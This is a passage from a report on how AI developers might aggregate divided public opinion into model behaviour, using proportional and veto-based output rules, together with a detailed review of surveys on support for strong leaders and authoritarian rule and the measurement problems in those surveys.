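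Some newer rules try to give minorities something more definite than the chance to form a group. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing a model's outputs among groups in proportion to their size. It starts from the problem of near-ties. If 51 per cent of raters prefer one answer and 49 per cent the other, standard training tends to produce the first answer every time, and if a few raters changed their minds, it would produce the second every time. Under the proposed rule, the model would give the first answer 51 per cent of the time and the second 49 per cent.

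When there are three or more answers, pairwise comparisons do not reveal exactly how many people like each answer best. But anyone who likes an answer best must prefer it to every rival, so its share of first choices cannot be larger than its support in its worst head-to-head contest. Kim and colleagues calculate this upper limit for each answer and make the model give answers in proportion to their limits.

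In the earlier example of three essays on strong leaders, 51 per cent of raters put the favourable essay first and 49 per cent put the balanced one first. Each essay's lowest share of the vote against another essay is 51 per cent for the favourable essay, 49 per cent for the balanced one, and zero for the critical one, because everyone prefers the balanced essay to it. So the model writes the favourable essay 51 per cent of the time and the balanced essay 49 per cent. The Borda count would always produce the balanced essay, and the Copeland rule would always produce the favourable one.

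A minority thus gets a guaranteed share of the outputs, but not a veto. The share matches the group's size when there are two options, but can fall well short of it when there are many. Kim and colleagues also prove that no rule can both guarantee every group a share and always choose an option that beats all others in head-to-head votes. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, standard training picked films that people preferred to a random choice about 78 per cent of the time. The proportional rule did so about 60 per cent of the time, because it also picks films for people with less common tastes.

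Responding in proportion to public opinion works for a model that voices opinions, since different users can hear different views, but it works poorly for requests for help. If 60 per cent of a country want assistants to help the president bypass parliament, a proportional model would write an aide's plan for doing so six times in ten. An aide who kept asking would have a 94 per cent chance of getting the plan within three attempts. Even if only 20 per cent wanted the model to help, the aide would have an 89 per cent chance within ten attempts, so a guarantee meant to protect minorities would let a small illiberal minority get its way against everyone else.

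### Giving each group a veto over its worst options

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that gives minorities a limited veto. The rule is based on the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A group of voters can block an option if all its members prefer a large enough share of the alternatives to it. A group with 30 per cent of the voters must prefer more than 70 per cent of the alternatives, and a group with 60 per cent must prefer more than 40 per cent. Each group can therefore rule out roughly its own share of the options, starting with those it likes least.

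In practice, a language model writes many draft statements. The developer then picks voters at random, and each in turn strikes out the remaining draft they like least, until one is left. The number of drafts and votes needed depends on how accurate the developer wants the result to be, not on the size of the population.

Unlike group-aware consensus, the rule protects every coalition, including one that no clustering algorithm would find. In an example from Chooi and colleagues, a language model writes neutral summaries 99 per cent of the time and otherwise insults a minority. If that minority were the sect, its 20 members, who make up 2 per cent of the population, could block the insults because they prefer the other 99 per cent of drafts. But the veto weakens as hostile drafts become more common. If a tenth of the drafts insulted the sect, its members would prefer only the other 90 per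 cent and could not block any of the insults on their own.

A veto of this kind also depends on which drafts people see. Suppose a language model writes ten constitutions for the divided country, and each side prefers all of the drafts that match its view to all of the others. If three drafts free the president from parliament and seven do not, the 40 per cent prefer 70 per cent of the drafts to each of those three. They need more than 60 per cent, so they can block all three. If the drafts split five and five, the 40 per cent cannot block anything. The 60 per cent can block every draft that keeps parliament in control, because they prefer half of the drafts to each of those and need only more than 40 per cent.

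The majority wins a yes-or-no vote, as it does under the even division. The 40 per cent are safe only if fewer than 40 per cent of the drafts favour the president. For this reason, Chooi and colleagues say that the source of drafts must be broadly acceptable to the voters. One source they suggest is a language model that answers from the viewpoint of randomly chosen voters. In this country, about 60 per cent of such drafts would favour the president, and the minority would lose. The rule does better if some drafts are compromises that people on both sides can accept.

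Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, strengthen the veto by asking people to say which options they find acceptable as well as to rank them. An option needs the approval of at least half the voters, and a minority that disapproves may still block it. The minority's power depends on its size relative to the number who approve. A united group of 10 per cent of voters can always rule out about 11 per cent of the options, one of 25 per cent can rule out a third, and one of 40 per cent can rule out two-thirds.

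Dong and colleagues tested several rules for accepting AI answers on 319 cases in which people had ranked four answers to an ethical question and could mark any as unacceptable. In 50 cases, a simple majority threshold accepted at least one answer that a minority was entitled to block. A proportional veto with no majority requirement accepted an answer that fewer than half of people approved of in 52 cases. Combining the veto with a majority requirement avoided both problems. In 175 cases, at least one answer was acceptable to everybody, so developers who look for common ground can find it on many questions about what a model should say.

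The divided country is a harder case. With five drafts on each side, the 40 per cent can now block every draft that frees the president, because they need to prefer only a third of the drafts to it and they prefer half. But if the 60 per cent find the other five drafts unacceptable, those drafts cannot win majority approval. No draft is then approved, and the developer's default applies.

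## How many people endorse authoritarian government

A country where 60 per cent of adults want a leader unconstrained by parliament or the courts would be unusual but not unprecedented. When Pew surveyed 24 countries in 2023, two-thirds of Indians approved of such a leader, as did about half of Indonesians, Kenyans and Mexicans, but only one in twenty Swedes. Other pollsters have since asked related questions in Latin America, Romania and the United States, and their results depend heavily on exactly what they asked people to approve.

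### Pew's survey of 24 countries

*Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* (Wike, Fetterolf and colleagues, 2024) reports how 30,861 adults answered a Pew survey between February and May 2023. Pew asked whether each of five systems of government would be a good or bad way of governing the respondent's country. In one system, "a strong leader can make decisions without interference from parliament or the courts", and in another, "the military rules the country". The other three were rule by elected representatives, rule by experts, and citizens voting directly on major issues.

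In the median country, 26 per cent called rule by a strong leader good, and 15 per cent said the same of military rule. The median of 31 per cent that Pew Research Center reports for authoritarian government counts everyone who approved of at least one of the two, and the share ranges from 8 per cent in Sweden to 85 per cent in India. The separate figures are more informative. This table gives the percentage of people in 13 of the countries who called each system good:

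| Country | Strong leader | Military | Elected representatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 67 | 72 | 79 |
| Kenya | 52 | 43 | 76 |
| Indonesia | 51 | 69 | 76 |
| Mexico | 50 | 58 | 78 |
| South Africa | 47 | 46 | 64 |
| Nigeria | 43 | 37 | 76 |
| Brazil | 36 | 42 | 63 |
| South Korea | 35 | 12 | 76 |
| United Kingdom | 31 | 17 | 85 |
| Argentina | 27 | 36 | 67 |
| United States | 26 | 15 | 75 |
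| Germany | 16 | 6 | 86 |
| Sweden | 5 | 5 | 87 |

In three countries a majority supports rule by a strong leader, but only India's majority is large. In Kenya, 47 per cent called the idea bad, and Pew Research Center describes both Kenya and Mexico as roughly split. Supporters in Indonesia lead by 18 points with only 51 per cent, because 33 per cent were opposed and the rest gave no answer. The strength of support also varies. In India, 29 per cent of adults called the system very good, compared with 7 per cent in Mexico, where another 43 per cent called it somewhat good.

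Pew asked about each system separately, so people could approve of both a strong leader and elected representatives. In India the shares who approved of each add up to 146 per cent, so at least 46 per cent of Indians approved of both. By the same arithmetic, at least 51 per cent approved of both elected representatives and military rule, although a country can hardly have both at once. Some of them may have meant only that they would accept either, and some may tend to agree with whatever a pollster suggests.

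An AI model that accurately matched Indian opinion would praise an unchecked leader in about two answers out of three and elected representatives in about four out of five. A user who asked only the first question would get a misleading idea of what Indians want. Requiring agreement across groups would not resolve the conflict, because it could reject both views. A proposal for an unchecked leader, with 67 per cent support, would miss the Collective Constitutional AI cut-off of 0.723 however its supporters were distributed. With two groups of equal size, a proposal to favour elected representatives would also fail, because even an evenly spread 79 per cent scores only 0.62.

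Pew also asked people to say in their own words what would help improve how democracy works in their country. The share who proposed replacing democracy reached 1 per cent only in Greece, Israel and Spain. One Greek man wanted martial law, and an Israeli man wanted a strong leader who did not have to answer to unelected courts.

The question partly explains the contrast with the 31 per cent, because it asked for ways to improve democracy. People who would happily do without democracy could say so only by ignoring that request. In about half the countries, supporters of authoritarian systems were also much less likely than other people to suggest anything. Those who did answer often had ordinary complaints. A British woman asked for more spending on health care and affordable housing, and an Australian woman said that people on pensions were struggling to eat. In Brazil and Kenya, supporters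 of authoritarian systems were more likely than others to want a complete change of leaders. Many people who tell a pollster that an unchecked leader would be good therefore do not seem to have a change of regime in mind when they think about what is wrong with their country.

Support for a strong leader is usually lower in richer countries, with a correlation of −0.80 between support and income per head. Support also varies by income and age within countries. In the United Kingdom, 47 per cent of people with below-median incomes approved of a strong leader or military rule, compared with 27 per cent of those with higher incomes. In the United States, 38 per cent of adults under 30 approved of one or the other, compared with 26 per cent of those aged 65 and over. The result of a public-input process therefore depends partly on who takes part.

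Between 2017 and 2023, approval of a strong leader rose in eight of the 22 countries that Pew surveyed in both years, including from 27 to 50 per cent in Mexico and from 6 to 16 per cent in Germany. It fell in four, including from 24 to 15 per cent in Hungary. A developer relying only on the 2017 survey would have badly underestimated support in Mexico six years later. The 2023 figures still appear to be the latest on strong leaders, since the results released in June 2026 from Pew's spring survey concern satisfaction with democracy (Pew Research Center, 2026).

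### Democracy and unchecked presidents in Latin America

A more recent survey asks about democracy and its limits in more detail. The *2026 Pulse of Democracy*, by researchers at Vanderbilt and Notre Dame, draws on 25,282 interviews in 21 countries of the Americas. According to *About the AmericasBarometer*, by Vanderbilt's Center for Global Democracy, the survey uses national probability samples of voting-age adults. In Latin America, interviewers carry devices that let supervisors check each interview's location, while people in the United States and Canada answer online.

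Noam Lupu, who directs the centre, reports in Americas Quarterly's *Support for Democracy—but also Strongmen—Is Rising in Latin America* (2026) that 65 per cent of people in Latin America agreed that democracy, whatever its problems, is better than any other form of government. That is six points more than in 2023, and support rose in nearly every country and in all age groups. Mariana Rodríguez Vargas, one of the researchers, said at the launch that they did not yet know whether the rise would last, according to Scanlon's *Notre Dame-Vanderbilt report* (2026).

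The researchers also asked seven questions about democratic norms and placed respondents on a scale of illiberal majoritarianism, or support for an elected leader without checks. In El Salvador, the Dominican Republic, Honduras and Guatemala, more than 60 per cent of respondents scored in the upper half. Someone just above the middle may only want a president to face fewer obstacles, so it does not follow that 60 per cent would close the courts.

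Across the region, these people are more likely than others to say they support democracy. They are less likely to say so only in Chile, Argentina and Uruguay. Abby Córdova of Notre Dame told the launch audience that many of the 65 per cent also agree with illiberal actions by presidents, and that democracy might mean something different to them than it does to researchers.

When developers write an AI system's rules from statements that people vote on, people may agree on a statement but disagree about what it means. In much of Latin America, a statement that the AI should support democracy, like the one in Collective Constitutional AI, could win broad agreement even though some people would expect the AI to help protect the courts from the president and others would expect it to help the president bypass the courts. The developer, or the model itself, would then have to decide which interpretation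 to follow.

### El Salvador

Salvadorans are the strongest supporters of illiberal majoritarianism in Latin America. Their president, Nayib Bukele, has governed since 2022 under a state of emergency that allows arrests without a court order, which he says he needs to fight gangs. The Tico Times' *El Salvador Faces Fastest Democratic Decline in Latin America* (2025) reports that a Congress under his control approved indefinite re-election in July 2025. The US Congressional Research Service cites an index that now classes El Salvador as a moderate autocracy and ranks its democratic decline as the steepest in the region.

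Support for democracy in El Salvador rose by seven points between 2023 and 2026, and Bukele's approval rating of 83 per cent is the highest in the survey. Eight per cent of Salvadorans had been victims of crime, the lowest rate in the hemisphere. A separate international survey, the Democracy Perception Index 2026, asked people whether their country was heading in the right direction. Democracy Without Borders reports that Salvadorans gave the second most positive answers, after the Chinese.

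Salvadorans seem aware that they gave up civil liberties. A majority believe that the country's last authoritarian regime respected those liberties more than the present government does. This makes it hard to dismiss their support for the government as a factual mistake that a developer could correct. It is also some evidence that people answered honestly rather than praising the president out of fear, which is a concern because the police can arrest people without a court order. Frightened people would probably not have rated his government below a dictatorship on civil liberties.

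Lupu concludes that Salvadorans consider a government legitimate if it wins elections and delivers results, and that they see anything that holds back a popular president as an obstacle to democracy. This fits the figures well. But Salvadorans have not yet had to choose between Bukele and elections, because he is popular enough to win them. Nor have they had to decide whether they would still want an unchecked president if crime returned. Their answers are much better evidence of what they will accept from a successful leader than of the powers they would want his successor to have.

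### What changes when the wording changes

Two polls of Americans in March 2026 found quite different levels of support for authoritarian government. YouGov's *Types of Government* (2026) reports the opinions of 1,095 adult citizens on various systems, which the poll identified only by name. Five per cent had a favourable opinion of dictatorship, and 78 per cent had a very unfavourable one. Ipsos' *Americans Seek Balance of Power and Accountability in Government* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,000 adults for a group called the Online Courtroom Project. In that survey, 6 per cent strongly favoured authoritarian rule over democratic rule and another 12 per cent somewhat favoured it.

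Before asking respondents to choose, Ipsos gave them an unflattering description of authoritarian governments. It said they typically have one strong leader or a small group in charge, with little accountability to citizens. The leaders often stay in office without limit, choose all the judges and control the media, the courts and education, and they often favour nationalistic and religious ideals over immigrants and minorities. Even so, more people chose this system than viewed dictatorship favourably in the YouGov survey. The word "dictatorship" may put people off, since many regimes that match the description call themselves something else. Ipsos also made everyone choose between the two systems, while YouGov let people say they did not know.

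Pew's 2023 question had no hostile label or description, and 26 per cent of Americans approved. Three years separate that survey from the other two, so some of the difference may be a real change in opinion.

INSCOP Research's *Tipul de regim preferat* (2026) reports telephone interviews with 1,100 adults in Romania between 13 and 16 July 2026. Asked to choose between two statements, 47.2 per cent of respondents chose the one saying that democracy is preferable even if it sometimes brings more conflict and political debate, and 46.3 per cent chose the one saying that a less democratic regime may be preferable if it ensures more order and stability. The difference is within the margin of error of nearly three points.

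*Nearly half of Romanians would accept authoritarian regime that ensured order, stability* (Dumitrescu, 2026), a Romanian press report, made this sound more drastic by replacing "less democratic" with "authoritarian". A country can become less democratic and still be a democracy, for example by making it harder for small parties to enter parliament. Someone who would accept that change for the sake of stability would not necessarily accept a ruler whom nobody can remove.

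Answers to INSCOP's second question suggest that many respondents had something milder in mind. INSCOP asked whether it matters more that power is under democratic control, even if decisions take longer, or that decisions are quick, even with less democratic control. Of the respondents, 60.6 per cent chose democratic control and 29.5 per cent chose speed. Even if everyone who chose speed or gave no answer had also preferred the less democratic regime, they would make up only 39.3 per cent of the sample. So at least 7 per cent of the Romanians surveyed said both that a less democratic regime might be preferable and that democratic control matters more than speed.

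The polling firm AboutPeople surveyed people in Greece, France, Sweden, the United Kingdom and Romania between 25 November and 16 December 2025. According to AzVision's *1 in 5 Europeans say dictatorship might be preferable* (2026), which carries a report by POLITICO, 22 per cent said that a dictatorship may be preferable to democracy in certain cases. Slightly more, 26 per cent, agreed that they "wouldn't mind if" a capable and effective leader "limited democratic rights" and was not accountable to citizens, while 69 per cent rejected the idea.

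| Pollster | Date and sample | What people endorsed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | March 2026, 1,095 US adult citizens | Dictatorship, by name | 5% |
| Ipsos | March 2026, 1,000 US adults | Authoritarian rule over democratic rule, after reading a description | 18% |
| Wike and colleagues | March 2023, 3,576 US adults | A strong leader free of Congress and the courts | 26% |
| AboutPeople | November–December 2025, five European countries | Dictatorship, in certain cases | 22% |
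| AboutPeople | The same | A capable leader who limits rights and is not accountable | 26% |
| INSCOP Research | July 2026, 1,100 Romanian adults | Quick decisions over democratic control | 29.5% |
| INSCOP Research | The same | A less democratic regime, if it brings order and stability | 46.3% |

Within each country or group of countries, support is lowest where the wording is harshest and highest where it is mild or includes a promised benefit. Comparisons between pollsters are rough because their samples and methods differ. INSCOP's two results are easier to compare because they come from the same interviews, yet they differ by almost 17 points. A developer who wanted to know whether Romanians would accept less democracy could get "nearly half" or "under a third", depending on the question asked.

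### Elections, checks or results

People who give these answers could be endorsing an end to elections, an elected leader without checks, or giving up checks only as long as the government delivers results. There is little sign that many people want to stop electing their leaders. Five per cent of Americans view dictatorship favourably, and *Two in three Americans say U.S. democracy is in danger of failing* (Ipsos, 2026) reports that 75 per cent said in June that they valued elections even if their own party sometimes lost.

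The best evidence that some people would accept unelected government is the support for military rule in India, Indonesia and Mexico, since soldiers do not usually take power by winning votes. In all three countries, though, more people approved of government by elected representatives than of military rule. Some supporters of military rule may picture the army keeping order alongside an elected government.

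The Vanderbilt researchers posed a harder choice, between a political system that guarantees fair elections and one that guarantees an income and basic services. Only 46 per cent of Americans and 35 per cent of Canadians chose elections, the lowest shares among 20 countries. The highest were in Haiti, with 84 per cent, and Peru, with 77. The result shows that Americans and Canadians put a high value on economic security, but not that they want elections to end. A system that guarantees an income can also hold elections, and people who have always had elections may assume that they will continue.

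Support for loosening particular checks is much more common, even among people who reject authoritarian rule. In Ipsos's March survey, only 14 per cent of Americans said that President Trump should not have to follow court rulings he believes are wrong. But 33 per cent said he should use executive orders to overturn or change laws passed by Congress if he believes it is in the country's interest. And 44 per cent would let him suspend due process, the right to a lawyer and a hearing, though most of them only in limited circumstances such as a threat to national security. Since only 18 per cent favoured authoritarian rule, about a quarter of all respondents must have favoured democratic rule and also been willing to let the president suspend due process. (These questions name Trump, so they partly measure what people think of him, and Good Authority's *More Republicans now support strong leaders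 who bend the rules* describes how Americans' support for strong leaders moves with the party in power.)

The promise of results seems to explain much of this support. That promise is explicit in INSCOP's question about order, and in El Salvador the government has already delivered results. The Democracy Perception Index also found that in 62 per cent of countries, the most common view of democracy's main purpose was that it should improve living standards and well-being.

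Lupu examines surveys from 14 countries in which respondents compared their present democracy with the authoritarian government that came before it. Those who thought democracy protected freedom better were more likely to reject censorship, one-party rule and presidents who override the courts or Congress. Believing that democracy produced better economic growth was barely associated with rejecting these things. A public that values democracy mainly for its economic results may therefore do little to defend checks on presidential power when a popular president removes them.

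On this evidence, publics that favour illiberal government mostly want to free an elected leader from checks. Many want this for the sake of safety, order or prosperity, so their support is conditional. A Salvadoran who accepts arrests without a court order because the gangs have gone has not agreed to accept them if the gangs come back, or if the next president uses them against his family. A rule in a model's constitution to help the president overcome the courts would omit these conditions, unless its drafters also specified what the president had to deliver and who would judge whether he had.

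## What survey answers in favour of a strong leader mean

One survey question about strong leaders cannot record conditions like these, and a favourable answer may not show support for unchecked rule. In four surveys between 2022 and 2024, young people in Britain answered almost identically worded questions about a leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections. The shares in favour were 13, 27, 52 and 61 per cent. Opinion cannot have moved that much, because the surveys with 13 and 52 per cent in favour took place within weeks of each other. Some of the difference may come from who took part, but it also raises doubts about whether the question measures the attitude it is meant to measure (its construct validity).

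### Reading only half the question

Duffy and Morini (2025) compared the four surveys in *Do Gen Z really want a dictatorship?* The two low figures come from large academic studies, and the two high ones from quick polls of people who answer online surveys for small payments. The answer options explain part of the gap. The British Election Study, which found 13 per cent, let people say they neither agreed nor disagreed, or that they didn't know, and 30 per cent of young respondents gave one of those answers. The World Values Survey, which found 27 per cent, offered no middle option. But the poll that found 61 per cent used the same wording and options as the World Values Survey. Duffy and Morini suspected that people who hurry through a poll see "strong leader", think that nobody wants a weak one, and agree before taking in the rest of the statement.

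An experiment in February 2025 varied the wording of a question about strong leaders for just over 2,000 people aged 13 to 27, who were randomly split into three groups. One group said whether the UK would be better off with a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections. The second saw the same wording, with the part about parliament and elections in bold capitals. The third saw "dictator" in place of "strong leader".

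| Version | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong leader | 39% | 23% | 31% |
| Strong leader, second half in capitals | 28% | 32% | 34% |
| Dictator | 22% | 24% | 47% |

The capitals cut agreement by 11 points but raised disagreement by only three. Most of the lost agreement moved to the middle option, so many people who notice the second half seem unsure about it rather than opposed. The capitals may also lead respondents to think the pollster sees something wrong with the idea.

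Duffy and Morini then asked those who had agreed what they meant. Of those who had agreed with the original wording, 61 per cent said that MPs should still be able to check the leader. Only 6 per cent of everyone in the "dictator" group wanted a dictator, no checks by MPs and no national elections. These answers greatly lower the estimate of illiberal support, although Duffy and Morini acknowledge that people may feel challenged by such follow-up questions, and some may have backed down.

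The 6 per cent figure understates illiberal majoritarianism, however, because people with that outlook want to keep elections. Among those who saw the original wording, 39 per cent agreed, and a third of these, or about 13 per cent of the group, said that MPs should have no control over the leader. One participant in the experiment wrote, "I think we should have elections, but parliament is a scam to me."

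### What people picture

Pollsters can use cognitive interviews to find out what a question means to people. The interviewer asks the question, then asks what the person was thinking of. GESIS, a German social science institute, interviewed 16 people this way about the milder statement that Germany benefits from having a strong leader in government, even if the leader bends the rules to get things done. All of them liked the idea of a strong leader. The six who agreed with the statement tended to picture trivial rule-bending, such as acting without the party's approval, while the five who disagreed tended to picture a leader who breaks the law. Several mentioned Angela Merkel's refugee policy, and others mentioned Putin or Hitler. Two people with the same view of law-breaking could therefore give opposite answers.

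GESIS suggested asking instead about a leader who sometimes makes decisions single-handedly. This wording is clearer but describes something much milder, since a chancellor can make many decisions alone without breaking any rules.

Translation can also affect the answers. When GESIS tested a German version that used the word "Führer", eight of the ten people interviewed mentioned Hitler or the Nazi era, and only one agreed with the statement. Differences between countries in surveys like Pew's may therefore partly reflect the connotations of the local word for "leader".

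Pew Research Center's *Using cognitive interviewing to design survey questions about democracy* describes a similar problem with a question, asked in interviews in Australia and the United Kingdom, about whether a leader could ban protests in the capital. Most interviewees thought such a ban would be inconsistent with democracy, yet nearly all said it would be acceptable in rare circumstances. Many were thinking of the coronavirus lockdowns. Pew decided that it would be misleading to report these answers as public acceptance of protest bans, and did not consider the question fit for its global surveys in that form.

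Some people want a strong leader to heal divisions rather than to silence opponents. *Strong leaders not strongmen*, a set of studies in the United States and Canada, distinguishes authoritarian leaders from unifying and heroic ones. Rigoli (2026), in *A Causal Map Framework to Explain Support for Strong Leaders in Politics*, found in three experiments that support often depends on the situation. People, including those on the left and in the centre who generally dislike strong leaders, may support one only when they think the leader would foster unity.

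All of this suggests that the usual question overstates support for illiberal government, but the question may still measure some authoritarian attitudes. Brigevich and Wagner (2025), in *Anti-establishment versus authoritarian populists and support for the strong(wo)man*, found across nine countries that support for a strong leader goes together with nationalism and the belief that majorities should get their way.

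### Choosing between candidates

Researchers can also test whether people who say they want a strong leader would choose one. In a conjoint experiment, people see pairs of invented candidates and pick the one they prefer from each pair. The candidates' features, such as their policies and their respect for the courts, vary at random and independently of one another, so researchers can work out how much each feature helps or harms a candidate.

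In *Using survey experiments for construct validation*, Snagovsky and Werner (2024) studied people who had said they wanted leaders who bend the rules or ignore parliament and elections. In a survey experiment, even these people were less likely to choose candidates who ignored democratic institutions and refused to compromise. Earlier tests had supported the validity of the strong-leader questions because answers to them correlated with related attitudes. The same researchers' *Decisive or Dictatorial* reports an experiment with 6,000 people in the United Kingdom and Australia. Those who agreed with a statement in favour of a strongman still clearly preferred democratic leaders, and supporters of populist and extremist parties differed very little from other voters.

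But people who prefer democratic candidates may still give up democracy for something else. In *Do voters support democracy at all costs?*, Werner and Snagovsky (2025) found that voters in the same two countries would accept breaches of democratic norms from a candidate who agreed with them closely on policy.

These results are compatible. Suppose a voter gives a candidate 10 points for respecting the courts and up to 30 for sharing the voter's policies. If two candidates have the same policies, the one who respects the courts wins by 10 points. If the other candidate is 20 points better on policy, the voter chooses him anyway. The first finding lowers the estimate of how many people want unchecked rule for its own sake, but the second raises the estimate of how many would tolerate it, and a president who wants to escape the courts needs only their tolerance.

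Both countries are long-established democracies, where few people have lived under an unchecked leader, so the experiments are weak evidence of what people in India or Indonesia mean when they favour a strong leader.

### What people mean by democracy

Questions about democracy itself have the opposite fault, because they make publics look more liberal than they are. Kaftan (2024), in *Lip service to liberal democracy in Western Europe?*, asked 14,000 people in Britain, France, Germany and Italy what "democracy" meant to them, and used a statistical method to group words that tended to appear together. People mostly wrote about elections, freedom of speech and everyone having a say. The only common theme that came close to a limit on majority power was equal rights and opportunities, which made up 9 to 10 per cent of the answers in each country. Hardly anyone mentioned independent courts,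 the separation of powers or minority rights.

Kaftan notes that people who do not think of courts first may still value them when asked. But telling a pollster that they support democracy does not show whether they think an elected president should obey a judge.

Some people's idea of democracy is itself authoritarian. The World Values Survey asks how essential various things are to democracy, including people obeying their rulers and the army taking over when the government is incompetent. Kirsch and Welzel, cited by Kaftan, argue that where many people call such things essential, high support for democracy can amount to support for autocracy. Having only a vague idea of democracy may matter too. Pew Research Center's *Those who can't define democracy are more open to authoritarianism* reports the pattern in its title from surveys in Australia and the United Kingdom.

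People who support democracy often also support authoritarian alternatives, as in India. In *Conceptualizing and Measuring Support for Democracy*, Claassen, Ackermann and colleagues (2024) report that more than 90 per cent of people in most countries call a democratic system good. Yet they note that in a 2017 study of 38 countries, Sweden was the only one where more than half of people both supported democracy and rejected every authoritarian alternative. These findings raise the estimate of illiberal support, because people who endorse democracy may also accept an elected leader without checks, as in Latin America.

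### Asking about particular institutions

Claassen and colleagues tried to avoid the word altogether. They wrote 17 questions about the eight parts of liberal democracy in V-Dem's definition, such as free expression, fair elections and courts that can restrain the government, and put them to samples in 19 countries. Most of the samples came from online panels that matched the population on certain characteristics, so they are less reliable where online polling is less developed. The researchers then chose seven questions that worked well together:

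| Part of liberal democracy | Illiberal position that respondents judge |
|---|---|
| Free expression | The government may censor media that criticise it too much |
| Free association | The country would be better off with one party |
| Universal suffrage | Uninformed voters cast doubt on everyone's right to vote |
| Fair elections | Governments may bend electoral rules if their opponents have done so |
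| Courts | The government may ignore rulings that people regard as politically biased |
| Parliament | The government should ignore parliament if it gets in the way |
| Equality before the law | The government may bend the law to solve pressing problems |

Someone who supports a strong leader because he wants decisive government can reject all seven, but in practice the attitudes are related. The average correlation between the seven-question scale and support for a strong leader was −0.52. Questions that mention democracy correlated more weakly with the scale, averaging between 0.25 and 0.33. A strong-leader question is therefore a better guide than a question about democracy to whether someone values courts, parties and a free press. It is more useful for comparing people than for counting how many want unchecked rule.

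The correlation of −0.52 may overstate the link. The full set of 17 questions includes liberal and illiberal statements, but all seven in the shorter set are illiberal. Anyone who tends to agree with statements regardless of their content will look illiberal on all seven, and will probably endorse a strong leader too.

The full set also shows that people do not always accept or reject liberal democracy as a whole. Answers about its different parts were highly consistent with one another in only six of the 19 samples, and tended to be more consistent in richer countries. In Hungary, where Viktor Orbán's party had kept winning elections as democracy declined, supporters of liberal democracy were more likely than its opponents to question universal suffrage on the grounds that voters are easily misled. In Spain, supporters tended to be less keen on letting courts overrule the government, perhaps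 because the conflict over Catalan independence had politicised the judiciary. In Chile and Peru, after violent protests, they were less keen on protecting the right to protest.

A developer can infer little about a person's other views from one illiberal answer. A Hungarian who distrusts voters, for example, may want more limits on the government, not fewer.

### Whether people hide their views

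People may also understand a question but lie when they answer it. Someone who lives in a democracy and wants to end it might be embarrassed to say so, and surveys would then underestimate support for illiberal government. Kaftan tested this with a list experiment, which lets researchers estimate how common an opinion is without learning which individuals hold it.

The sensitive statement was that it would be better if the respondent's country were not a democracy. Kaftan asked one-fifth of the sample directly whether they agreed with it. Another two-fifths saw a list of three other statements and said how many they agreed with, but not which. The remaining two-fifths did the same with a list that added the sensitive statement. Assignment to the lists was random, so both groups should agree with the three shared statements equally often on average, and any difference between their averages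 should come from the sensitive one. If the average was 1.5 for the short list and 1.6 for the long list, about 10 per cent of people must agree with the sensitive statement.

| Country | Agreed when asked directly | Estimate from the lists |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 7.9% | 10.6% |
| United Kingdom | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| France | 15.0% | 17.0% |
| Italy | 19.5% | 20.8% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The method works only if the extra statement does not change how people judge the others, and if few people agree with everything on the list, since an answer of "four" reveals that they agree with the extra statement. It is also imprecise, with a margin of error of about six points given about 1,400 people per list and answers that typically vary by 0.8 of a statement. Kaftan's result therefore makes widespread lying unlikely, but a few people in every hundred could be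 lying without being detected.

Kaftan's respondents answered online, without an interviewer. Magalhães and Aarslew (2025), in *Survey measures of democratic attitudes and social desirability bias*, examined whether people overstate their support for democracy to impress interviewers. The European Social Survey asked about democracy in 24 countries in two rounds, about eight years apart, and the pandemic forced six of them to switch from face-to-face interviews to questionnaires that people filled in alone. If people had been overstating their support, it should have fallen in those six countries compared with the others. Magalhães and Aarslew found no clear fall. The closest result to one was a drop of 0.8 points, on a scale from 0 to 10, in the importance people gave to minority rights.

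Britain and Finland ran both versions at the same time, which makes the comparison cleaner. People who answered alone found a strong leader above the law less acceptable than those who spoke to an interviewer did, by 0.27 points in Britain and 1.03 in Finland. If people had been hiding authoritarian views from interviewers, we would expect those who answered alone to find such a leader more acceptable.

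Magalhães and Aarslew also ran a list experiment in Portugal on whether the government should be able to ignore court rulings regarded as politically biased. They used two pairs of lists, so that everyone saw the sensitive statement once, and again found no sign of concealment. However, with only 379 people, they could have missed quite a lot of concealment. They mention an earlier study in Honduras that found people hiding a preference for authoritarian rule, but only to a small extent. On this evidence, embarrassment hardly changes the estimate in Europe.

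Under an authoritarian government, people have more reason to hide opposition, so surveys may overstate support for the ruler. Magalhães and Aarslew note that list experiments under such governments have found important differences from direct answers. The plan for *Russian Presidential Voting Behavior 2018* shows how such experiments protect people. Interviewers handed everyone a card with four harmless statements and asked only how many were true of them. For some people, the card had a fifth statement, that they had voted for Vladimir Putin. The harmless statements included wanting Russia to have a high standard of living, which nearly everyone would accept, and knowing the first name of the Constitutional Court's chair, which few people would, so hardly anyone would have to answer "none" or "all".

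Fear does not always explain most of a ruler's popularity. In 2015, list experiments by Frye and colleagues put support for Putin at about 80 per cent, within ten points of what Russians said when asked directly.

### Agreement bias and careless answers

British respondents rated both democracy and a leader above the law more favourably when an interviewer asked the questions. Magalhães and Aarslew suspect agreement bias, a tendency to agree with statements or rate things positively whatever their content. Unlike embarrassment about holding illiberal views, this bias inflates support for both liberal and illiberal proposals.

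Agreement bias can create an apparent majority for a strong leader. Suppose 20 per cent of people agree with any statement, and the rest divide 40 to 60 against an unchecked leader. A statement in favour of such a leader gets 20 + 32 = 52 per cent agreement. The opposite statement, that every leader should answer to parliament and the courts, gets 20 + 48 = 68 per cent. The two figures add up to 120 per cent, and the extra 20 points are the people who agree with both. A pollster who used only the first statement would report a majority for unchecked rule, so it is better to give each statement to half the sample.

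Careless answers have a different effect if people choose them at random. Suppose 5 per cent of respondents toss a coin between two answers. Half of them, or 2.5 per cent of the sample, choose the authoritarian answer whatever everyone else thinks, so:

observed share = 0.025 + 0.95 × share among careful respondents

To recover the share among careful respondents, a pollster subtracts 0.025 from the observed share and divides the result by 0.95. The observed 5 per cent of Swedes who approved of a strong leader becomes 2.6 per cent. Pew Research Center's (2024) median of 26 per cent becomes 24.7 per cent, and an observed 85 per cent becomes 86.8 per cent.

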